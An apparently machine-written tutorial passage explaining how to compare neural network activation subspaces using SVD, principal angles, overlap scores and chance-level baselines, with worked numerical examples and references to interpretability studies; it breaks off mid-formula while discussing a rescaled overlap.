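# Comparing neural activation subspaces with principal angles, truncated SVD and canonical correlation

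## Activations as a matrix, and the two spaces in which they can be compared

Subspace comparison methods use linear algebra and statistics to measure whether two sets of neural activations vary along the same directions. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, use these methods to compare one model's activations on two kinds of input, or two models' activations on the same inputs. Neuroscientists apply them to brain recordings. The result is usually a number between 0 and 1.

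If we give a language model 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, we can score how much the two sets of activations at one layer vary along the same directions. A score of 1 means that the main directions of one set all lie within the space spanned by those of the other, and a score of 0 means that the two sets of directions are at right angles. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) measured a simple version of this across 12 small language models, using the angle between the single direction of greatest variation for harmful prompts and the one for benign prompts. The angle ranged from 39° in Llama-3.2 to 78° in Qwen3.5, and squaring the cosines gives scores of 0.60 and 0.04. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the two kinds of prompt share a main direction in the Llama-3.2 family but almost nothing in the Qwen3.5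 family. How well this interpretation holds depends on the number of directions, the number of prompts and the width of the layer.

### From prompts to a matrix

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation here means that list at one layer for one input. Its length d is the width of the model, which is 896 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model in Llorente-Saguer's study and 1,024 for the Qwen3.5 model. Geometrically, an activation is a point in d-dimensional space.

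Stacking the activations for n inputs gives the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per activation coordinate. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, uses this layout. *Keep It CALM* (2026), on removing unsafe concepts from image generators, puts inputs in the columns instead. This swaps the roles of left and right in every formula below, so the layout is worth checking before copying code.

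Each row of the matrix holds one vector, so the vectors for a prompt's many tokens must be reduced to one. Llorente-Saguer's main analysis takes the largest value of each coordinate over all the prompt's tokens. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last token, and fills each row with the difference in activations between two matched prompts, one that elicits a behaviour such as refusal and one that suppresses it. On the same prompts at the same layer, Llorente-Saguer found that taking the maximum and taking the last token gave directions for "harmfulness" about 73° apart.

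The next step is usually centring, which subtracts each column's mean from that column so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes this as removing the effect of translations in activation space, and as typical but not strictly required. If a researcher centres the harmful and harmless prompts separately, the difference between their two averages disappears from the comparison. In Llorente-Saguer's data, that difference accounted for most of the separation between the classes. Scoring prompts along the direction of the difference ranked a random harmful prompt above a random benign one about 97.5% of the time, and this direction lay on average 82° from the benign prompts' main direction. A comparison of separately centred sets therefore compares how harmful prompts differ among themselves with how harmless ones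 do, and its score could be high even in a layer where the two kinds are very easy to separate.

### The singular value decomposition on a small example

Suppose a layer has only three coordinates and there are four prompts.

| | Raw activation | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 14, 22, 6 | 2, 11, 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 22, 16, 4 | 10, 5, −1 |
| Prompt 3 | 2, 6, 4 | −10, −5, −1 |
| Prompt 4 | 10, 0, 6 | −2, −11, 1 |
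| Column mean | 12, 11, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |

A direction is a vector of length 1. The projection of a prompt onto it is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The variance along the direction is the sum of the squared projections divided by n − 1. Along the first coordinate axis the variance is (4 + 100 + 100 + 4)/3 = 69.3, along the second 97.3, and along the third 1.3. The four prompts project onto the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) at 10, 10, −10 and −10, which gives a variance of 133.3, the maximum over all directions.

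The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds that direction, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. It writes the matrix X as X = USVᵀ. The columns of V are these directions, called the right singular vectors. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, and the columns of U are the left singular vectors. The columns of U and the columns of V each form an orthonormal basis, meaning that the vectors in each set have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

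*Singular value decomposition and principal component analysis* (Wall, Rechtsteiner and Rocha, 2003) gives a method that works by hand, although software uses faster and more accurate ones. The first step is to compute XᵀX, which for the centred example has the rows (208, 144, 0), (144, 292, 0) and (0, 0, 4). The second is to find the eigenvectors of XᵀX, the directions it stretches without turning. Multiplying (0.6, 0.8, 0) by XᵀX gives (240, 320, 0), which is 400 times the original. The other two eigenvectors are (−0.8, 0.6, 0), which is stretched by a factor of 100, and (0, 0, 1), which is stretched by a factor of 4. These three vectors are the right singular vectors, and the square roots of their stretch factors, 20, 10 and 2, are the singular values. The last step is to project the prompts onto each right singular vector and divide by its singular value. The projections onto the first,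 10, 10, −10 and −10, become (½, ½, −½, −½), the first left singular vector. The second is (½, −½, ½, −½) and the third is (½, −½, −½, ½).

Each prompt's activation vector is now a weighted sum of the three directions. Prompt 1 is 10 times the first direction plus 5 times the second plus 1 times the third: (6, 8, 0) + (−4, 3, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (2, 11, 1).

A truncated SVD keeps the k largest singular values and drops the rest. With k = 2, prompt 1 becomes (2, 11, 0), and the sum of squares of the whole matrix falls by 4, from 504 to 500. With k = 1, prompts 1 and 2 both become (6, 8, 0), so they can no longer be told apart, and the sum falls by 104. In both cases, as Wall and colleagues note, no other matrix of the same rank (built from as few directions) is closer to the original in squared error. The activation subspace is the span of the k directions kept, meaning every point that combinations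 of them can reach. Here it is a line for k = 1 and the plane of the first two coordinates for k = 2. Projecting an activation onto the subspace means finding the nearest point in it. Choosing k is a separate problem, and the choice can change the result of a comparison.

For a centred matrix, the SVD is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), the standard statistical method for summarising many variables by a few. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) show in *Principal component analysis* that the right singular vectors of the centred matrix are the directions that PCA finds, and that each squared singular value divided by n − 1 is the variance along its direction. In the example, the variances are 133.3, 33.3 and 1.3, or 79.4%, 19.8% and 0.8% of the total. The top direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), is the first principal component, PC1. Jolliffe and Cadima reserve "principal component" for the list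 of projections, while Sharma and colleagues, like much of the interpretability literature, use it for the direction.

The equivalence fails without centring. The top direction from the SVD of the raw numbers in the table is (0.69, 0.69, 0.22), which is about 5° from the average activation and 15° from PC1. It mostly reflects the average position of the points, and only secondarily their spread. Two raw matrices with similar averages can therefore have similar top directions, however their activations vary across prompts.

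The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. (−0.6, −0.8, 0) is as valid as (0.6, 0.8, 0), and two software packages may return opposite signs. Measures of agreement between directions therefore ignore the sign, for example by squaring the cosine.

### Feature space: same coordinates, any inputs

The decomposition yields two bases, one on each side of the matrix. The rows of X are points in the feature space, which has d dimensions, one per activation coordinate (three in the example). The right singular vectors belong to this space. The columns are points in the data space, which has n dimensions, one per input (four in the example), and the left singular vectors belong to that space. Two matrices can be compared in either space. Both comparisons produce a list of cosines, and the code may differ by only a transpose, so they are easy to confuse, but they measure different things. Comparing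 in the feature space requires both matrices to use the same activation coordinates, while comparing in the data space requires the same inputs in the same order.

A comparison in feature space needs the columns to match. Coordinate 17 has to be the same quantity in both matrices, which in practice means the same model and the same layer. The inputs can be anything, in any number. The opening question about harmful and harmless prompts belongs here. So does a question in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026): does a model encode answers in the same few directions in two different languages? For each language, the study builds a centred matrix with one row per answer, keeps the first eight right singular vectors, and computes the cosines of the angles between the two resulting subspaces. (Those angles, the principal angles, are the basic tool for comparing subspaces of more than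 one dimension.)

Two separately trained models fail the matching condition even when their widths are equal. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain that layers read from and write to the residual stream through linear maps, so applying an invertible linear transformation to the whole stream and adjusting every weight matrix to compensate would give the same function with completely different coordinates. They tested this with random rotations on a model whose normalisation step they had altered so that it no longer depended on the axes, and the loss on test text barely changed. The coordinates of real models are not wholly arbitrary, since a few of them carry unusually large values, which Elhage and colleagues tentatively trace to the optimiser. But these large values give no reason to expect coordinate 17 of one model to correspond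 to coordinate 17 of another.

In the small example, suppose a second model computes exactly the same things but stores them in a shifted order, so that the activations for prompt 1 are (1, 2, 11) instead of (2, 11, 1). Its top direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosine with the first model's top direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), is 0.48, which is an angle of 61°, and the squared cosine is 0.23. Anyone who treated that score as a measure of the models' similarity would wrongly conclude that they mostly differ.

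Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) found something like this in a real network, the early language model BERT. In *Subspace Chronicles*, they trained simple classifiers on BERT's activations and treated the directions that each classifier used as a subspace. The subspace angles between copies of BERT that began training from different random weights were consistently above 80°, although the classifiers performed about equally well on all the copies. Copies that began from the same weights and then saw slightly different text were closer, at around 60°.

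Fine-tuned models are a borderline case because they start with the same coordinates as the original model, but training may then change which directions represent which information. In three of the four model families that Llorente-Saguer tested, the direction separating harmful from benign prompts turned by 17° to 39° between the base model and its instruction-tuned version, and in Gemma-3 it turned by 73°. A newly fitted direction still worked well in the tuned Gemma-3, so the information was still present.

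### Data space: same inputs, any coordinates

In data space, the rows have to match instead. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes a neuron by its responses to a fixed set of m inputs, which makes it a vector in m dimensions, and a layer by the subspace that its neurons' vectors span. Two layers of different widths then give subspaces of the same m-dimensional space, so they can be compared without knowing which neurons correspond. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) likewise starts from two centred matrices with the same n examples and possibly different numbers of neurons. Canonical correlation, the best-known measure of this type, finds combinations of neurons in each network whose responses rise and fall together.

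A typical question is whether two image classifiers, trained from different random starting points, arrange the same images in the same way. To illustrate it, Kornblith and colleagues plot every image in a standard test set by its projections onto the first two principal components of one network, and colour the dots by those values. They then plot the same images, in the same colours, for the second network, and the two plots look alike. The principal components, as vectors of neuron weights, could be entirely different in the two networks without changing the plots.

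In the small example, the model with shifted coordinates has exactly the same left singular vectors as the original, so a comparison in data space correctly finds perfect agreement. That comparison fails when the inputs don't match. Swapping prompts 2 and 4 in one of the matrices changes its top left singular vector from (½, ½, −½, −½) to (½, −½, −½, ½), which is orthogonal to the original. The right singular vectors do not change. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues chose principal angles in feature space because their linguistic tasks came from different datasets, and methods based on canonical correlation assume the same inputs on both sides.

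Gallego, Perich and colleagues made both kinds of comparison on one set of motor cortex recordings in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (2018). They recorded about 66 neural units at a time in monkeys performing several wrist and grasping tasks, and reduced the activity in each task to 12 dimensions with PCA. They could compare the tasks in feature space because the units were the same throughout a session. The three smallest principal angles averaged 8°, 11° and 15°, far below the thresholds of 31°, 39° and 45° set with surrogate data. They then used canonical correlation, among other tools, to test whether the activity inside those subspaces also followed a similar course over time. Unlike the first comparison, this one requires moments in one task to be matched with moments in the other.

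Some questions can't be answered in either space, such as whether harmful prompts in Llama-3.2 occupy the same directions as harmless prompts in Qwen3.5. The two matrices share neither coordinates nor inputs, so a cosine between their directions would be meaningless. Running both models on the same list of prompts would allow a comparison in data space, but it would show how similarly the models arrange those prompts, which is a different question. Llorente-Saguer's 39° can still be set beside the 78°, because each angle is measured between two sets of prompts inside a single model, where the coordinates match.

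## Principal angles and the scores built from them

A single angle fully describes the relative position of two lines through the origin. Llorente-Saguer's 39° and 78° are angles of this kind. For planes and larger subspaces, a full description requires a list of angles, one for each dimension of the smaller subspace, according to *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (Mandolesi, 2021). Camille Jordan introduced these principal angles in 1875 in *Essai sur la géométrie à n dimensions*. *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (Hotelling, 1936) brought the same geometry into statistics, where the cosines of the angles are the canonical correlations between two sets of variables.

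### The definition

The modern definition, which Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, put in a form suited to computers, is a repeated search. Take all vectors u of length 1 in the first subspace and all vectors v of length 1 in the second, and find the pair with the smallest angle between them. That angle is the first principal angle, θ₁, and the pair u₁, v₁ are the first principal vectors. Then search again, but only among vectors u at right angles to u₁ and vectors v at right angles to v₁. The best remaining pair gives θ₂. The search stops when the smaller subspace has no directions left. In symbols,

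cos θᵢ = max uᵀv, over unit vectors u and v in the two subspaces, with u ⟂ u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁ and v ⟂ v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁.

The principal angles are ordered from smallest to largest. They all lie between 0° and 90°, because replacing v by −v turns any angle above 90° into one below 90°.

An open book shows how this works for two planes in three dimensions. Both pages contain the spine, so the first search finds the spine in each plane and θ₁ is 0°. Each page then has one direction left, at right angles to the spine, and the angle between those directions is the angle between the pages. Any two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space share at least a line, so their smallest principal angle is 0° whatever data produced them. More generally, subspaces of dimensions p and q in a d-dimensional space share at least p + q − d dimensions when that number is positive. The number of principal angles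 equal to zero is the dimension of the intersection.

The angles are unique, but the principal vectors may not be. If the two planes are identical, every direction in one matches itself in the other, so any perpendicular pair of directions can be the principal vectors.

### Computing the angles

Björck and Golub replaced the search with a single small SVD. Their method takes a d × p matrix A, whose columns are an orthonormal basis of the first subspace, and a d × q matrix B, whose columns are an orthonormal basis of the second. For activation subspaces, the leading right singular vectors already form such bases. The product M = AᵀB is a p × q matrix of the dot products between the two sets of basis vectors, and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles.

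Every unit vector in the first subspace has the form Ay, where y is a unit vector of p weights, and every unit vector in the second has the form Bz, where z is also a unit vector. Their dot product is (Ay)ᵀ(Bz) = yᵀMz. Finding the closest pair of vectors therefore means maximising yᵀMz over unit vectors y and z, and the maximum is the largest singular value of M. Because the columns of A are orthonormal, u is perpendicular to u₁ exactly when y is perpendicular to y₁. Under that restriction and the matching one on z, the maximum is the second singular value, and each later pair gives the next singular value in the same way.

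The principal angles do not depend on the choice of basis. Any other orthonormal bases of the same two subspaces have the form AQ and BR, where Q and R are square orthogonal matrices (rotations or reflections), and M becomes QᵀMR. If the SVD of M is YCZᵀ, then QᵀMR = (QᵀY)C(RᵀZ)ᵀ, which is an SVD with the same singular values in C. Flipping the sign of a singular vector or swapping two of them therefore does not change the principal angles.

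Suppose one plane is spanned by the first two coordinate axes, e₁ and e₂, and another by e₁ and w = cos 60° e₂ + sin 60° e₃ ≈ (0, 0.5, 0.87). The table of dot products has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). It is diagonal, so the cosines are 1 and 0.5 and the principal angles are 0° and 60°.

The vectors (e₁ + w)/√2 and (e₁ − w)/√2 form another orthonormal basis for the second plane. With this basis, the rows of M become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.35, −0.35). A researcher who compared the basis vectors pair by pair would find no match better than 45°, but the singular values are still 1 and 0.5.

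The bases have to be orthonormal. With the basis vectors e₁ and (e₁ + w)/√2, which both have length 1 but are only 45° apart, the singular values are 1.24 and 0.28, and the first can't be a cosine because it exceeds 1. This problem arises when a subspace comes from something other than an SVD. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) take some of their subspaces from regression coefficients, which they orthonormalise first so that arbitrary scaling and skew don't affect the result.

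Very small angles are hard to compute accurately from their cosines. Near zero the cosine is about 1 − θ²/2, so an angle of 10⁻⁸ radians lowers it by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is too small a change for double-precision arithmetic to represent. *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors* (2025) reports that the cosines of angles below about 10⁻⁸ typically came out equal. Björck and Golub instead compute the sines, which are the singular values of (I − AAᵀ)B, the part of the second basis orthogonal to the first subspace. Sines lose precision near 90° in the same way, so the SciPy library combines the two methods.

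Activation subspaces are rarely that close, and in double precision the issue seldom matters. It can matter in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, because cosines above about 0.998 round to 1. Code that computed the cosines in bfloat16 would return 0° for any angle below about 3.6°. Converting the matrices to a more precise format first prevents this.

### From a list of angles to one score

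Papers usually report one number instead of the list. The table gives the common choices for three pairs of subspaces. The planes are the ones above. The random pair is two random four-dimensional subspaces of a ten-dimensional space, taken from *Principal Angles* in the documentation of the MATLAB library sparse-plex. The cosines of their principal angles are 0.97, 0.82, 0.67 and 0.17. The last column is for two ten-dimensional subspaces that share nine directions and have their tenth directions at right angles.

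| Summary | Two planes | Random pair | Nine of ten shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 0° | 14.6° | 0° |
| Largest angle | 60° | 80.4° | 90° |
| Mean cosine | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Mean squared cosine (subspace overlap) | 0.625 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Sum of squared cosines (projection kernel) | 1.25 | 2.09 | 9 |
| Chordal distance | 0.87 | 1.38 | 1 |

The smallest angle depends only on the best-matched pair of directions. In the random pair of subspaces it is under 15°, which looks like close agreement, but the other three angles are about 35°, 48° and 80°. The same documentation also compares six unrelated random subspaces with one another, and the smallest angle ranges from 14° to 47° across the 15 pairs.

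The largest angle has the reverse problem and is usually too strict for comparing two sets of activations. If two ten-dimensional subspaces share nine directions and their remaining directions are orthogonal, the largest angle is 90°, the same as for two completely orthogonal subspaces. The largest angle suits problems in which every direction must be right. *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) describes it as the worst-case misalignment and a useful distance between subspaces of the same dimension. *Improved Analysis of the Accelerated Noisy Power Method* (2026), which studies algorithms for computing principal components, tracks the tangent of the largest angle between the estimated subspace and the true one, because once that angle is small all the others are too.

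Averages use the whole list. The subspace overlap is the mean squared cosine, and Shai and colleagues give three equivalent formulas for it:

overlap = (1/m) Σ cos² θᵢ = (1/m) ‖M‖²_F = (1/m) tr(P_A P_B),

where m is the smaller of the two dimensions. The squared Frobenius norm ‖M‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all the entries of M, so the overlap doesn't need a second SVD. P_A = AAᵀ and P_B = BBᵀ are the matrices that project onto each subspace, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the two planes the squared entries add up to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and dividing by 2 gives 0.625. With the diagonals as a basis they are 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125, with the same total.

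Projecting a unit vector onto a subspace preserves a fraction of its squared length equal to the squared cosine of the angle between them. Because the overlap uses squared cosines, it is the average share of squared length that a random vector from the smaller subspace keeps when projected onto the larger one. In the second plane, e₁ keeps all of its squared length and w keeps a quarter, for an average of 62.5%.

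Shai and colleagues used the score to follow a small transformer as it trained on data from five independent hidden processes. They estimated one activation subspace for each process. The subspaces overlapped substantially at the start. By the end, the overlap had fallen markedly for all ten pairs, but only in the first two principal components, matching the two dimensions each process needs.

An average doesn't show how the agreement is distributed across directions. Two planes with angles of 0° and 90° have an overlap of 0.5, and so do two planes with both angles at 45°. The first pair has a line in common and is otherwise perpendicular, while the second pair shares no direction. With eight or ten directions, the full list of cosines fits on one line of a paper and shows how the agreement is distributed.

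Without the division by m, the score is the projection kernel. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) applies it to weights instead of activations, comparing the subspaces that different attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) read from and write to. In the small GPT-2 model, each of these subspaces has 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so the score runs from 0 to 64. It behaves like a count of shared dimensions, and is exactly that count when both subspaces are spanned by vectors from one orthonormal set. The paper also lists two variants from earlier work, the square root of the kernel and the square root taken after dividing the kernel by m. The second gives 0.79 for our two planes.

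Chordal distance is the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles, or √(m − projection kernel). At a fixed number of directions, it ranks pairs of subspaces in the reverse order of the overlap. But the distance for a given overlap grows with the number of directions. An overlap of 0.625 corresponds to a distance of 0.87 between planes and 4.3 between 50-dimensional subspaces.

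All these scores count every direction in a subspace equally, however much the activations vary along it. In the four-prompt example, the direction with 79.4% of the variance and the one with 19.8% would have the same weight. Yamagiwa and colleagues wanted this equal weighting. An older measure for attention heads, the Composition Score, weights each direction by its singular values, and they argue that a few dominant directions can then outweigh the overall overlap. Across all pairs of heads, the rankings from the two measures correlated at 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlation fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that fall is a selection effect, since keeping only pairs that score high on either measure weakens any correlation, but the two measures do pick out different pairs of heads as the most closely related.

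### Mean cosine and mean squared cosine

Papers from the same year use different averages under similar names. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. For each kind of question, it searches for a subspace in which swapping activations between two prompts changes the answer predictably, and it measures the overlap between these subspaces by the mean cosine. *JIVEAdapter* (Abdali and Cameron, 2026) uses the mean squared cosine, as Shai and colleagues do. Its method fine-tunes one model for many tasks and matches a new task to an earlier one by comparing the main directions of their gradients, which indicate how training on each task would change the weights.

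Both averages are 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The mean squared cosine is at most the mean cosine and at least its square, so a mean cosine of 0.5 can go with an overlap from 0.25 to 0.5. Abdali and Cameron report overlaps near 0.2 between tasks, and the same subspaces could have a mean cosine as high as 0.45.

The mean cosine and the mean squared cosine can rank pairs of subspaces differently, so no formula converts one to the other. Two planes whose principal angles have cosines of 1 and 0 score 0.5 on both measures. Two planes with cosines of 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.6 on the mean cosine and 0.36 on the mean squared cosine, which makes them more similar than the first pair by one measure and less similar by the other. Abdali and Cameron reuse the components of the earlier task with the highest overlap, so changing the average could change which task they select.

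### Subspaces of different sizes

The two subspaces often have different dimensions. A researcher who keeps enough directions to cover 95% of the variance may keep 8 for one set of prompts and 16 for another. There are then eight principal angles, and all the averages above divide by 8. If the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one, every cosine is 1 and so is the score, even though the larger subspace has eight dimensions that the smaller one lacks. A single direction inside a 100-dimensional subspace also scores 1.

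Researchers sometimes want to know whether one subspace contains another. Feucht and colleagues found that the best subspaces for a question's answer have 8 dimensions for months and 16 for plain addition. They argue that the model reuses its general addition mechanism for months, so it makes sense to ask whether the months subspace lies inside the addition subspace. Dividing the projection kernel by the dimension of either subspace gives the share of that subspace that lies inside the other. Full containment would give 8/8 = 1 for the months subspace but 8/16 = 0.5 for the addition subspace, so a score of 1 in one direction would not show that the two tasks use the same subspace.

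Dividing by the smaller dimension also makes the score easy to inflate. Adding directions to the larger subspace can raise the sum of squared cosines but never lower it, and the divisor stays the same. If the larger subspace spans the whole layer, the score is 1 for any data. The chance level, the overlap expected between unrelated subspaces of the same dimensions, also rises as the larger subspace grows.

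Two formulas for chordal distance agree only when the subspaces have the same dimension. For a line inside a plane, the formula based on the sum of squared sines gives a distance of 0. The formula based on projection matrices, ‖P_A − P_B‖_F/√2, gives 0.71 because it also counts the plane's unmatched dimension.

Mandolesi's solution is an angle that depends on the order of the two subspaces. Its cosine is the product of all the principal cosines when the first subspace is no larger than the second, and the angle is 90° otherwise. For example, the angle from a line to a plane containing it is 0°, while the angle from the plane to the line is 90°. The product is the factor by which volumes in the first subspace shrink when projected onto the second, so many moderate principal angles can combine into a large one. Ten principal angles of 30° give a combined angle of 76°, and the random pair in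 the table gives 85°, which is more than its largest principal angle.

### The smallest principal angle and the top directions

The top-direction score, the squared cosine between the two top directions, looks like the first entry in the list of squared principal cosines. It is generally a different number, and never a larger one. Let a₁ and b₁ be the top directions of two activation matrices, and suppose that each activation subspace includes its own top direction, as a truncated SVD ensures. Then a₁ and b₁ are unit vectors in the two subspaces, so they are one of the pairs that the search for θ₁ considers, after a change of sign if their dot product is negative. The search returns the largest dot product of any pair. Hence

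cos θ₁ ≥ |a₁ᵀb₁|,

and the smallest principal angle is at most the angle between the top directions.

When each subspace has only one direction, the angle between the top directions equals the first principal angle. With more directions, the two angles measure different things. Each top direction is the one along which a single data set's activations vary most, so it depends on that data set alone. The first principal vectors are the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, and the activations may hardly vary along them.

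Suppose that, for the two planes in the worked example, the first data set has its top direction at (0.6, 0.8, 0), as the four prompts did, and the second varies most along w. The cosine between these directions is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the top-direction score is 0.16 and the angle is 66°, wider than either principal angle (0° and 60°). If the second data set varied most along e₁ instead, the cosine would be 0.6, the angle 53° and the score 0.36. The planes are the same in both cases, with an overlap of 0.625.

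When each subspace has at least two dimensions, the top-direction score can take any value from 0 to cos² θ₁, depending on where the variance falls within the subspaces. The score also gives only a weak lower bound on the overlap. The product a₁ᵀb₁ is one entry of M, so the sum of all the squared entries is at least the top-direction score, and the overlap of two k-dimensional subspaces is at least that score divided by k. At k = 10, the overlap could be anything from 0.06 to 1 for Llorente-Saguer's Llama-3.2 prompts, where the score is 0.60, and anything from 0.004 to 1 for the Qwen3.5 prompts, where the score is 0.04.

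## How much overlap chance alone produces

Unrelated subspaces rarely have an overlap of exactly 0. Two random lines in a plane are almost never perpendicular, and two large subspaces of a narrow layer can overlap heavily by chance. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its chance level. The simplest definition of "unrelated" is uniformly random, meaning that every orientation of the subspace is equally likely.

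### The average overlap of two random subspaces

The squared coordinates of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so if the vector's direction is uniformly random, each averages 1/d by symmetry. The squared cosine of the angle between the vector and any fixed direction also averages 1/d, because we can choose the axes so that the fixed direction is one of them. The squared sine of this angle follows a beta distribution with parameters (d − 1)/2 and 1/2, which Bar and Wells (2021) use to detect correlated variables in *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry*. For large d, the cosine is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

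In a layer of width 1,024, like that of the Qwen3.5 model, this standard deviation is 1/32, or about 0.03. Llorente-Saguer measured an angle of 78° between the main directions of harmful and harmless prompts in that model. The cosine of that angle is 0.21, more than six standard deviations from 0. The top-direction score of 0.04 is close to 0, but it is over 40 times the 0.001 expected by chance.

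For larger subspaces, let A be a random p-dimensional subspace and B any q-dimensional one. Rotating the whole space can't change the average of the projection matrix P_A over all orientations, so this average must be a multiple of the identity matrix I. The trace of P_A is always p, so the average is (p/d)I. The average of tr(P_A P_B) is then (p/d) tr(P_B) = pq/d, and dividing by the smaller dimension gives

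average overlap = pq / (d · min(p, q)) = max(p, q)/d.

This holds even if only one of the two subspaces is random. The smaller dimension cancels out, so in a layer of width 1,000, the chance level is 0.1 whether a 100-dimensional subspace is compared with a single direction or with another 100-dimensional subspace.

Two planes in a layer of width 4,096 have a chance level of 0.0005. For two 50-dimensional subspaces in a layer of width 768, as in small GPT-2, it is 0.065. When d is large, the overlap of a random pair is usually close to this average. For two k-dimensional subspaces, with c = k/d, the standard deviation of the overlap is about √2(1 − c)/d, or 0.0017 in the GPT-2 case. An overlap of 0.075 would be more than five standard deviations above chance, although a difference of 0.01 may be of no practical interest. Overlaps vary much more in small spaces. For four-dimensional subspaces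 of a ten-dimensional space, the chance level is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.08. The random pair used earlier to compare the summary scores, which has these dimensions, has an overlap of 0.52.

### The closest pair of directions

The smallest principal angle comes from the best-matched pair of directions, so chance alone produces much more overlap there than on average. *Multivariate Analysis and Jacobi Ensembles* (Johnstone, 2008) gives the distribution of the squared cosines between two random subspaces of dimensions p and q in a d-dimensional space. It is the Jacobi orthogonal ensemble, a standard distribution in random matrix theory. As p, q and d grow in proportion, the squared cosines fill an interval whose upper end is sin²((φ + γ)/2), where sin²(γ/2) = p/d and sin²(φ/2) = q/d.

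When both dimensions equal k, the angles φ and γ are the same and the upper end is sin²γ. The double-angle formula turns this into 4 sin²(γ/2) cos²(γ/2), so

largest squared cosine ≈ 4c(1 − c), for c = k/d up to one half.

For k = 50 and d = 768, the formula gives 0.24, nearly four times the mean of 0.065. The corresponding angle is about 60°. A researcher who expects unrelated subspaces to be at right angles could mistake this angle for partial agreement.

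In *Principal Angles Between Random Subspaces and Polynomials in Two Free Projections*, Aubrun (2021) derives the limiting distribution of the angles as the dimensions grow. When the two subspaces have equal dimension, the largest angle approaches 90° however small the smallest one is. When each subspace fills half the space, the angles spread evenly between 0° and 90°. Two random 384-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream would therefore include pairs of directions that nearly coincide.

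These limits are only approximate when the subspaces have few dimensions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of how language models represent arithmetic, uses simulation instead. To compare the subspaces of two concepts, it draws 1,000 pairs of random subspaces with the same dimensions and takes the fifth percentile of their smallest angles. At the study's median of nine dimensions in a layer of width 4,096, the limiting formula gives a smallest angle near 85°. A measured angle of 70° would be well below chance there, but above chance for two 50-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2.

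### Dimensions that two subspaces must share

Aubrun notes that when p + q exceeds d, random subspaces share exactly p + q − d dimensions, the minimum possible, with probability one. The smallest principal angle is then 0°, so the largest squared cosine is 1 rather than 4c(1 − c).

Two 455-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 142 dimensions, so their overlap can't fall below 142/455, or 0.31, even if all their other directions are at right angles. The chance level is higher, at 0.59, because the remaining directions of random subspaces also partly overlap.

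These dimensions come from a comparison in Delisle and Tan (2026), *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For each model, Delisle and Tan trained several sparse autoencoders that differed only in random seed, and asked whether their dictionaries covered the same subspace. They compared only the directions whose squared cosine with PC1 was more than five times the median. They had traced unstable features to massive activations, which make PC1 dominate the variance. In the table, the rank is the dimension of the span of these directions in one reference autoencoder, and the overlap is the average over its comparisons with four others. The last column rescales the overlap as explained below.

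| Model | Rank | Layer width | Overlap | Chance level | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 455 | 768 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
| Pythia-70M | 318 | 512 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 486 | 768 | 0.703 | 0.635 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 713 | 2,048 | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 4,096 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 4,096 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 3,584 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |
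| Gemma-2-2B | 585 | 2,304 | 0.548 | 0.272 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 352 | 3,584 | 0.457 | 0.117 | 0.39 |

On the raw scores, the GPT-2 dictionaries agree far better than those for Pythia-6.9B, at 0.683 against 0.274. But most of the GPT-2 score is chance. A simple correction is

rescaled overlap = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance),

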